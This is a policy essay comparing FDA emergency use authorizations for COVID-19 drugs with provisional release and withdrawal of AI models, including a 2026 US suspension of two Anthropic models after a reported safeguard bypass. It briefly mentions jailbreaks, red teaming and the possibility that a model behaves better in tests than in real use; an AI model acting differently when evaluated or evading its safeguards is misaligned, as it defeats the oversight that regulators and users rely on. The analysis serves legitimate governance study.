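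Defenders can say that a provisional decision isn't a mistake just because the product fails. If the FDA authorizes enough products, some will fail even when each decision was sound, and revocation limits the harm. The antibodies are the best support for this. Yoo and colleagues point out that without early authorization, patients would not have had these drugs while they still worked.

For hydroxychloroquine, the argument has a weak point because the evidence that corrected the FDA came from a British trial, not from the American system, and a regulator can't count on someone else running the right study at the right time. The WHO's Solidarity trial might have prompted the same correction fairly soon anyway, since the WHO announced on 17 June that the trial would stop testing the drug, but that wasn't an American trial either.

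### The case that the first authorization was the error

*Emergency Use Authorizations Are a Threat to Science*, an opinion article in The Scientist, accepts that EUAs are useful early in a pandemic but argues that they interfere with the trials that would provide the best evidence. Singh and Ravinetto say the hydroxychloroquine authorizations in several countries were somewhat premature and undermined trials. In *Regulatory Reactivity* (2021), Heled, Rutschman and Vertinsky go further and treat the COVID-19 EUAs as a case of the FDA departing from evidence-based decisions under outside pressure.

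The timing supports these critics. On the falling-use estimate above, 61% of the exposure came before the FDA's first safety warning, so no plausible revocation could have prevented it. A higher standard also would not have meant a long wait for every drug. The FDA authorized remdesivir, based on a randomized trial, just 34 days after it authorized hydroxychloroquine. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Wastes No Time In COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Reviews* reports that government bodies had requested two of the three fastest-reviewed EUAs, and that the FDA later revoked or limited those authorizations.

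Yoo and colleagues suggest requiring one successful randomized trial before an EUA. They found that EUAs backed by such a trial generally held up against later evidence unless the virus changed, and that hydroxychloroquine was the only drug in their review without one. Their review didn't cover convalescent plasma, which the FDA also authorized without a large randomized trial. Even a successful trial's result may not hold up. Two later trials found no benefit from remdesivir in hospital patients, and the estimated benefit of the antiviral pill molnupiravir fell from 48% to 30% in the full data.

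A strict rule would also have had drawbacks. The FDA relied heavily on laboratory data when it authorized bebtelovimab, and the application included only one clinical study, according to Katayama and Shikano. Waiting for a large trial would have left doctors without that antibody when sotrovimab failed two months later. A sensible rule would require a trial for drugs whose mechanism is doubtful, such as hydroxychloroquine, and accept laboratory evidence for a new antibody that works the same way as proven ones.

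Off-label use is the main problem for the critics' argument. Doctors were already giving hydroxychloroquine to huge numbers of patients, most of whom might have received it without the EUA. If so, the EUA did little direct harm, and the case against it depends mainly on its effects on trials and on the FDA's credibility.

### The case that the withdrawals were too slow or too broad

BioCentury noted in June 2020 that the FDA had taken more than six weeks to revoke the EUA after first raising safety concerns. The antibodies are a stronger example of slow action, because with Omicron the decisive evidence was available early and officials abandoned a partial measure they had ready. In the model, L matters most when T is short, so a regulator that gets evidence quickly gains the most from acting quickly.

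The complaint that withdrawals were too broad is strongest for patients with no good alternative. Governor DeSantis made this complaint about REGEN-COV and the Lilly combination, but it applies better to bebtelovimab, because 43% of infections were still susceptible to that drug when the FDA stopped its use. Britain kept sotrovimab available, which shows that a careful regulator could accept more uncertainty for such patients.

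Both criticisms can be right, since the FDA could have been too slow with REGEN-COV and too broad with bebtelovimab. Announcing a threshold in advance, with an exception for patients who had no other treatment, would have helped in both cases.

### Facts that would decide between the verdicts

The most useful missing figure is the number of patients who took hydroxychloroquine only because of the EUA. Hospital pharmacy records might still show how many stockpile tablets patients received and whether ordinary supplies had run out. If few patients took the drug because of the EUA, the authorization did little direct harm, however weak its justification. If hundreds of thousands did, the critics are probably right that revoking it in June was too late to matter much.

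The next question is how many of those patients would otherwise have joined a randomized trial. Researchers could compare trial enrollment at hospitals that received stockpile tablets with enrollment at similar hospitals that didn't. A clear drop would mean that the FDA had delayed the evidence it needed, which would make the defense that the system corrected itself much weaker.

For the antibodies, whether this approach worked depends on what other treatments each patient could have received that day. Records from January 2022 could show how many people received an ineffective infusion while a nearby clinic had sotrovimab or Paxlovid in stock. A high number would support the criticism that the FDA acted too slowly. Records from the following winter could show how many high-risk patients went untreated after bebtelovimab was no longer available. If there were many, that would support the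 criticism that the FDA's restrictions were too broad.

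## Whether the procedure suits AI systems

Provisional deployment of an AI system means releasing it on incomplete evidence, under conditions and with a stated way to withdraw it. An arrangement that worked like an EUA would contain:

- a release limited to certain users, uses or numbers of people;
- a stated standard of evidence for allowing the release;
- duties to report harms and to record how many people use the system;
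- a trigger, announced beforehand, for restricting or withdrawing it;
- someone with the authority and the technical means to carry out the withdrawal.

The hydroxychloroquine EUA had a limited release, a very low standard of evidence and patchy reporting. It did not specify what would trigger its revocation or restriction, and the FDA could not stop doctors from prescribing the drug off-label. The procedure should not be copied exactly for AI, but an improved version might be worth having.

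The main proposals for FDA-style AI regulation are all modeled on the FDA's ordinary approval process or on aircraft certification, rather than on the EUA. Both models require a company to show that its product is safe before selling it, so anyone defending provisional deployment has to draw on arguments for a stricter system.

### The case for approval before release

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The possibility of a veto gives the company a reason to test properly.

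Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) presents the most detailed design, which adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses for new aircraft. A developer planning to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. The application would include a timeline, a forecast of the model's capabilities and a plan for keeping it secure. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up a list of safety requirements, with an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and if the model passed, the regulator would issue a certificate setting the conditions for its use.

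Salvador argues that this is practical because only a few models are powerful enough to need it, and because developers already work in stages that a regulator could check one at a time. But that number may not stay small. *Certified Safe* itself notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a standard test. A threshold based on computing power would soon miss dangerous models unless the regulator kept lowering it, which would give the regulator many more models to examine.

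The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, focuses on incentives in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate because they cannot sell a new drug without approval. In AI, according to the report, large companies can treat fines as an ordinary business expense. The report also credits the FDA with much of what we know about drugs, since companies had little reason to study their products until they needed evidence to sell them.

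After a meeting of experts on the FDA and AI, the AI Now Institute also concluded that the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on the market. This is a serious problem for provisional deployment, because the regulator gives up its strongest leverage at the start. Most EUA holders still had a reason to cooperate, because they eventually wanted full approval. An AI developer would have no such reason unless its provisional permission expired by default and renewal required better evidence.

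The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, interviewed 20 experts for *Safe before sale* (2023). The report likewise recommends a gate before release, but it focuses more than the other proposals on what happens afterwards. Developers would have to disclose incidents, including near misses. The law would also require developers, the companies that deploy their models and the websites that host them to restrict, suspend or retire a model that caused harm, was misused or had security flaws.

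That is the closest any of these proposals comes to a rule for revocation, but its trigger is far too loose. People misuse every popular AI model, so applying the rule literally would mean retiring all of them. A workable trigger would need a threshold, like the 90% limit on resistant variants that the FDA set for the antibody pemivibart.

Salvador also argues that a regulator with the power to order recalls would control releases in practice, because it could immediately recall anything it would not have approved. The FDA's experience suggests that this depends on how much the regulator has to prove. The FDA could revoke the hydroxychloroquine EUA at any time, but it waited for a large trial. A regulator that waits for such evidence has much less control than one that can withhold approval.

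### Why approval may fit AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, is among the more cautious participants in this debate. He and Ezell list several conditions that make drug regulation work and argue that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) does not yet meet them, though they add that it might in the future.

An AI product is harder to define than a drug. The FDA authorizes a particular molecule, and because every patient takes the same one, regulators can pool reports from thousands of patients. An AI model can change when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) or connects it to other software. It isn't obvious which changes create a new product that needs its own approval, or whether a safety report about one version applies to the next. The company that deploys a model also often didn't build it, and may know little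 about how it was made.

One answer is to regulate particular uses. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach transfers best to finished applications, where someone can check whether a product does its job safely. Regulating uses works well for software that reads X-rays, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose model that can assist a cyberattack, because no application developer is responsible for that ability.

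**Nobody can list all the harms in advance.** Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. With frontier AI, regulators may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can think of, and may face others that nobody has imagined. Developers look for problems through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests, which before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave better in tests than in real use.

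They answer their own objection by arguing that regulators can learn. The US federal drug law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Statistics and clinical trials improved over the same decades, partly because regulators needed them. AI regulation could start with registration and incident reports and become stricter as testing improved.

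This is a good reply for harms that are frequent and recoverable. It is much weaker for catastrophes, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks might leave conditions that are hard to escape. The early history of drug regulation is also discouraging. In 1937, before the FDA could review drugs for safety, a company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. *Certified Safe* recounts that the agency sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died by then.

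A limited release can reveal harms that nobody thought of, which is the best argument for provisional deployment. But it can't rule out rare ones. If none of 100,000 users suffers a particular harm, then by a standard statistical rule we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If 100 million people then use the system, up to about 3,000 could still suffer that harm.

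**The risks can spread.** A harmful drug mostly hurts the person who takes it, but an AI model can help one person harm thousands of others, and a developer in a country with weaker rules can build a similar model and offer it everywhere. Carpenter and Ezell reply that large training runs need so much computing power that data center operators could probably detect them, and that countries would have to coordinate their rules. They also point out that looser rules don't always prevail, since European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and moved toward it. But that took decades, and an AI developer can move much faster.

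Even good rules need someone to enforce them after release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and by 2013 they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. Provisional deployment depends on evidence that arrives after release, so this record is a bad sign, especially since the FDA is one of the world's most powerful regulators.

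### The cost of waiting

The main objection to requiring approval before release is that people go without good products while regulators deliberate. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a review finding that 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union, compared with 8% in the United States. Another review found that the FDA had authorized only one of 26 AI devices for digital pathology available in Europe and Britain. Europe and Australia authorized DermaSensor, an AI device for detecting skin cancer, three years before the FDA did.

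These figures show that American patients have fewer products, but not that they are worse off. Some of the European devices may not help anyone, and some of their makers may never have applied to the FDA. Hydroxychloroquine was available very quickly, and hospital patients did not benefit from it. In the decision model for early authorization, delay does harm only to the extent that the product is likely to work, and we can't infer that likelihood from a count of available devices.

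Defenders of approval also point out that regulating only after harm has drawbacks. The AI Now Institute notes that regulators who do this usually rely on journalists, whistleblowers, outside researchers or consumers to discover the harm. These people have far fewer resources than the companies they investigate.

Even critics of regulation don't always want the loosest rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. Provisional deployment is an obvious compromise, provided the developer can actually withdraw the product.

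### Drugs and AI compared

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mostly on how people get it. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can cut off access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall those copies.

| Condition | COVID-19 drugs | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can harm be reversed? | Not in patients already treated | Sometimes | Sometimes, but misuse can continue |
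| Is there a decisive test? | Yes, for the main questions | For some abilities | For some abilities, until someone modifies the model |
| Who counts outcomes? | Hospitals and trial investigators | The provider, for use but rarely for consequences | Nobody reliably |
| Does the product change after release? | No, but the virus does | Yes, when the provider updates it | Yes, when anyone modifies it |
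| Is there a substitute? | Sometimes | Usually an older model | Usually, but users need not switch |
| Can every copy be withdrawn? | Largely for antibodies, not for hydroxychloroquine | Yes, unless someone steals it | No |

Many AI mistakes are easier to undo than a drug injury. A company can correct a wrong answer or restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't take back stolen personal data or instructions for making a weapon. Consent is a bigger difference, because patients had the right to refuse a drug under an EUA, while the victims of an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model. This lack of consent justifies a stricter standard than the EUA's "may be effective", even when the expected benefits to users are large.

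What a model can do is a separate question from what happens when people use it. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network can be quick and repeatable, like a neutralization test. Whether releasing the model leads to more break-ins is closer to the question about deaths that RECOVERY resolved, and no laboratory test can settle it. A good score on a safety test is therefore a stand-in for the outcome people care about, as the amount of virus on a swab was for survival in the French study of hydroxychloroquine, and it may be just as misleading.

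The provider of a hosted model can count its users exactly, whereas the FDA never knew how many patients had taken the stockpile's hydroxychloroquine. The provider could also give a new model to a random half of its users and keep the other half on the old one, which would supply the comparison group that the government's hydroxychloroquine survey lacked. For common harms, such as bad advice or faulty code, this could produce good evidence within days or weeks. However, the provider usually doesn't see what users do with the model's output. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, so someone independent would have to check the count.

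Evidence about a product becomes less useful when the product or its surroundings change. The antibodies stayed the same while the virus changed, and an AI model can similarly stay the same while users discover new ways to get past its safeguards. AI providers also change the product itself. A sensible permission would cover a specific version with specific tools and require new tests after a substantial update. Deciding which updates are substantial would be as contentious as deciding which variants were resistant.

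Hosted AI compares most favorably with drugs in the availability of substitutes. When the FDA restricted REGEN-COV in January 2022, patients had to look for other treatments that were in short supply. A provider that withdraws a new model can often move everyone back to the previous one the same day. This would disrupt some customers who had built products that depend on the new model's abilities, but few people would be left without a substitute. Some might switch to a competitor's model with the same problem, which would resemble doctors prescribing hydroxychloroquine off-label after its authorization was revoked.

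### How much time a withdrawal can buy

A provider can switch off a hosted model within minutes of deciding to, and this control made possible the 2026 suspension of two models from the AI company Anthropic. Getting the evidence is harder, and so is getting a company to act on it when the model earns a lot of money.

Even a perfect withdrawal restricts access to an AI model's abilities only until someone publishes an open-weight model that matches the withdrawn one. Anyone can then download a model with the same abilities.

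Suppose, for illustration, that downloadable models take three months to catch up with a new hosted model in general ability. The FDA took 79 days to revoke the hydroxychloroquine EUA. If it took that long to discover that the hosted model was dangerous and withdraw it, people could download a model of similar general ability only about 11 days later. If catching up took six months, the gap would be roughly 100 days.

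The real gap is hard to measure. A model that matches another on average may still be worse at the dangerous task, and a benchmark doesn't measure how many people will use a model for harm. Withdrawing the hosted model would still help, because many people who use a website would never run a large model on their own hardware. But the extra weeks would help mainly if someone used them, for example to fix security flaws the model could exploit.

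Nobody can fully revoke a model's weights once they are published. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting websites to take down harmful models, which would reduce new downloads but would not affect existing copies. Unlike the hydroxychloroquine tablets that remained in storage after the revocation, those copies don't run out or expire. Users can also remove the models' safeguards.

Early release with fast revocation is a reasonable approach for hosted models but a poor one for open-weight models with dangerous abilities. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first offer the model only on its own servers, for long enough to collect evidence. This would delay the benefits of open models, such as letting researchers study them and companies keep sensitive data in-house. For models that can't do much damage, the delay isn't worth it.

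### Provisional arrangements that already exist

#### AI software under COVID-19 EUAs

The FDA has already used EUAs for AI. In 2020 it authorized CLEWICU, software that predicted which intensive care patients were likely to develop respiratory failure or unstable circulation. In March 2021 it authorized an armband from Tiger Tech that used machine learning to look for signs of COVID-19 in people without symptoms. The armband was a screening tool and did not replace a diagnostic test.

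Most of Carpenter and Ezell's objections did not apply to these products. Each had one narrow purpose, and its maker could compare its output with the patient's outcome or an ordinary test result. A hospital that stopped using the software could return to its usual monitoring. An EUA can therefore work for a medical application that contains AI, as one would expect from the AI Now Institute's analysis, but we can learn very little from these products about general-purpose models.

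#### The European Union's derogation

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in policing or hiring, to complete a conformity assessment before release, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national regulator allow a particular system into use for a limited period while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. Other member states and the European Commission have 15 days to object.

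In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. The EUA statute has nothing like the discard rule, which is a good idea for AI, although it can't undo an arrest that relied on the system's output.

Article 46 lets a provider skip the usual procedure for a while, but the regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. In that important respect, it is stricter than an EUA. The article covers specific high-risk systems and does not provide a route for releasing a general-purpose model as such.

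EU lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 46 has few requirements to exempt anyone from, so nobody can yet say how well it works. AI in medical devices will mostly follow the separate exemption in the EU's medical device rules.

#### The FDA's 2026 pilot

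The closest current match to provisional deployment is an FDA pilot for digital health devices, including those that use AI. In *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the agency offered not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorization before sale, against selected manufacturers. It expected to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established forms of those diseases; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety. The devices must not pose a potential for serious risk, and clinicians must supervise the patients' treatment.

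Manufacturers can offer devices under the pilot only through ACCESS, a new Medicare payment program that ties payment to measurable improvements in patients' health. They must collect data on patients' outcomes and share it with the FDA, which also expects them to apply for ordinary authorization eventually. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page suggests interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.

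This arrangement is much tighter than the hydroxychloroquine EUA because the release is small, the devices are relatively low-risk and the manufacturers have to work toward a full application. The evidence standard sounds similar, though. The FDA considers whether there is a "reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit", and *Staying on TEMPO*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the agency has not specified how much evidence this takes.

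The pilot also repeats a weakness of the pandemic EUAs. In its notice, the FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan but doesn't require a comparison group. People often enroll in a program when their blood pressure or depression is unusually bad, and many would improve without it. Randomly assigning some patients to usual care would solve this, and a chronic disease program has more time to do so than a hospital did in March 2020.

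The notice also does not specify what would trigger withdrawal. Medicare may remove organizations that fail to meet standards for quality, safety or outcomes, and the FDA could presumably resume enforcing its rules, but manufacturers and patients do not know in advance what result would lead the FDA to do so. Because reports come every six months, a problem that begins just after one report might not appear until the next.

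The FDA announced the first participant, the glucose monitoring company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. The agency wrote in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it had not yet evaluated how effective the pilot's devices were for the uses in question. By late August it had chosen four companies, according to MedTech Dive. The other three, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, are SonderMind, which is making an app for depression and anxiety; Cadence, whose software helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medicines; and Limbic, which is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy.

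It is too early to judge the results, and four companies are too few to show whether the FDA could handle the full group of about forty.

#### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance. One proposal, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports in principle, is to rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Such a rating would be a sensible way to decide which products could be released provisionally. An app that suggests questions for a doctor's visit could qualify, while a system that orders drugs by itself probably should not.

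The FDA also asks about master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that a device maker can rely on without seeing it. Master files would address Carpenter and Ezell's point that the company deploying a model often doesn't know enough about it to test it properly. They would help most if suppliers also had to report changes to their models, since updating a model could alter every device that uses it.

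Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. Limbic's voice agent could change that if it composes its own replies, as such agents usually do. Medicare patients may then be using a generative AI therapist under the pilot before the FDA has decided how to test one.

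## An AI example: the suspension and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two general-purpose models from Anthropic, three days after their release. Anthropic shut both down, and they were back within three weeks. Officials had no statute like the one behind EUAs, so they used export-control law, which normally limits what American companies can send abroad.

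### From voluntary review to shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary review for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that none of this authorized a mandatory license for releasing a model, so developers could decline the review and the government could not use it to block a release.

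Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the review existed. Both are hosted, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

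At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a license before any foreign national could use either model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not cut off only foreign users at short notice, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that day, which was technically easy. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the recalled product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

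### Reasons and objections

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration said it feared hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's protections against cyber misuse. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other departments did not formally review the decision, and Kessler said the law did not require them to (hearing reported by S&P Global, 2026).

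Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It considered the weakness narrow and warned that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from its later tests. It reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the most worrying result in the Amazon report. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the United States could not withdraw through export controls. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account.

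The company had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, and CAISI's opinion was reported by Anthropic. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. If the government had stronger evidence, it did not make that evidence public.

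Secrecy was especially damaging here because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Outsiders therefore had a reason to want proof that the June order wasn't retaliation, although the earlier dispute doesn't show that it was.

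A stronger defense of the order is that a pause did little harm compared with a serious cyberattack. Stopping the RECOVERY trial over the Surgisphere study would have lost evidence, but engineers could keep testing Fable 5 while the public had no access. Officials can therefore reasonably suspend a hosted model on weaker evidence than they would need to ban it, provided the suspension is short. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House still had to ask the department, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what would end this suspension.

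### Was using a model an export?

The order depended on an unusual reading of the law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published on the national security law site Lawfare, called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. A user abroad who sends a prompt receives an answer, but not the model's parameters or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

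The department could reply that access is not so different from possession. A competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers to a very large number of questions, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that regulators do not normally treat the mere possibility of reconstructing a technology as a release of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

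An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### The return, and a narrower restriction

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 stayed offline. It was the version with stronger safeguards, but anyone could sign up for it, whereas officials could name every organization that would use Mythos 5.

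The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new technique. The classifier sent blocked requests to an older model, and it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

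OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of customers. The administration approved roughly 20 of them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer networks, but accepted it as the quickest route to a wide release. The administration then approved that release, which began on 9 July, as Quartz (2026) reported.

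Because this was a restriction rather than a withdrawal, it did less damage. Nobody lost a tool they already relied on, and OpenAI could keep learning from real use. However, use by 20 vetted organizations reveals little about how anonymous users would misuse a model, though it is more useful for showing whether the safeguards hinder legitimate work.

### Compared with the FDA's procedure

The table compares how the FDA ended or narrowed EUAs with how the Commerce Department handled the Anthropic models.

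| Point | FDA | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Whether the product may work and its benefits outweigh its risks, or a broader public health ground | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; power to control emerging technology |
| Published reasons | Required by statute | None; Bloomberg published the letter four days later |
| Kind of evidence | A large trial for hydroxychloroquine; laboratory and variant data for antibodies | A report of one weakness, plus an unpublished assessment |
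| Scope of the withdrawal | One product, sometimes one region | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice |
| Existing users | Hospital patients could finish hydroxychloroquine | Lost access the same day |
| Conditions for return | Sometimes a published threshold | Private negotiations |

The FDA's legal standard requires it to judge the product, while the export rules mainly concern who might get hold of it. Fixing Fable 5's safeguards persuaded the government to lift the controls, but foreign military intelligence could presumably still open an account under a false name. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's main criticism is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rule for using it.

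The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes FDA-style approval for AI but considers this informal system worse in some ways. It argues that an established regulator has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals. That overstates the protections in the EUA process, since Congress left courts little room to review EUA decisions. But Cato is right about published reasons. Anyone could check the FDA's case against hydroxychloroquine in June 2020, while nobody outside the government could check the case against Fable 5.

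To be convincing, the order should have included evidence from the start on whether attackers could use other models instead. The FDA made a similar comparison when it withdrew an antibody, considering what else patients could take. Withdrawing a model that might help attackers protects almost nobody if older models can do the same job. The House members asked whether other public models, including those anyone can download, had the same abilities.

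The FDA had avoided a similar problem by restricting sotrovimab by region instead of by each patient's variant, because every clinic knew its region. The Commerce Department restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. To apply that restriction to Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed to verify users' identities before the order arrived, which would have reduced their privacy somewhat. Restrictions by named organization, as with GPT-5.6 Sol and the return of Mythos 5, were much easier to apply.

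Immediately cutting off existing users is easier to defend for AI than for medicine, because an attacker who keeps access for a few extra days puts other people at risk. The suspension still burdened ordinary customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might have to check their compliance and validation rules before switching to another model, even though Anthropic's older models remained available.

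Nobody outside the negotiations knew what Anthropic had to do before its models could return. By contrast, the FDA stated what share of resistant variants would end use of the antibody pemivibart. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system that could support a similar threshold for AI models. It would rate each jailbreak (a technique for bypassing safeguards) on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find it. A government could publish a score that triggers suspension and a lower one that permits return. Someone independent of the developers should do the scoring.

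### The review framework since August

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the government must keep a model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the work.

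The framework leaves out open models. If the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, open models need review more than closed ones, because nobody can recall them after release. One defense of the omission is that American review can't stop foreign companies from publishing similar models. That weakens the case for including open models, but an American developer could still learn from review about a serious danger before making an irreversible release.

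The review may also not be fully voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process. That threat may get companies to take part, but it relies on a power whose limits nobody has defined.

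The administration has apparently still not published the framework. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project produced 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). By early November the government had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Commerce Department's testing center may also be losing its independence. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

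The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centers' checks would add time to each review, but the centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff. The tests could stay classified.

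In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and suggests that Congress might give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Any use of that power would require public disclosure and allow court review, and Congress might be able to override it. According to Nolan (2026), the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework.

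A temporary power would suit a case like Fable 5 best if each restriction expired after a few weeks unless officials published enough evidence to justify renewing it. Officials could still act on an early warning, and a company whose model turned out to be no more dangerous than its competitors' would not have to negotiate to have the restriction lifted.
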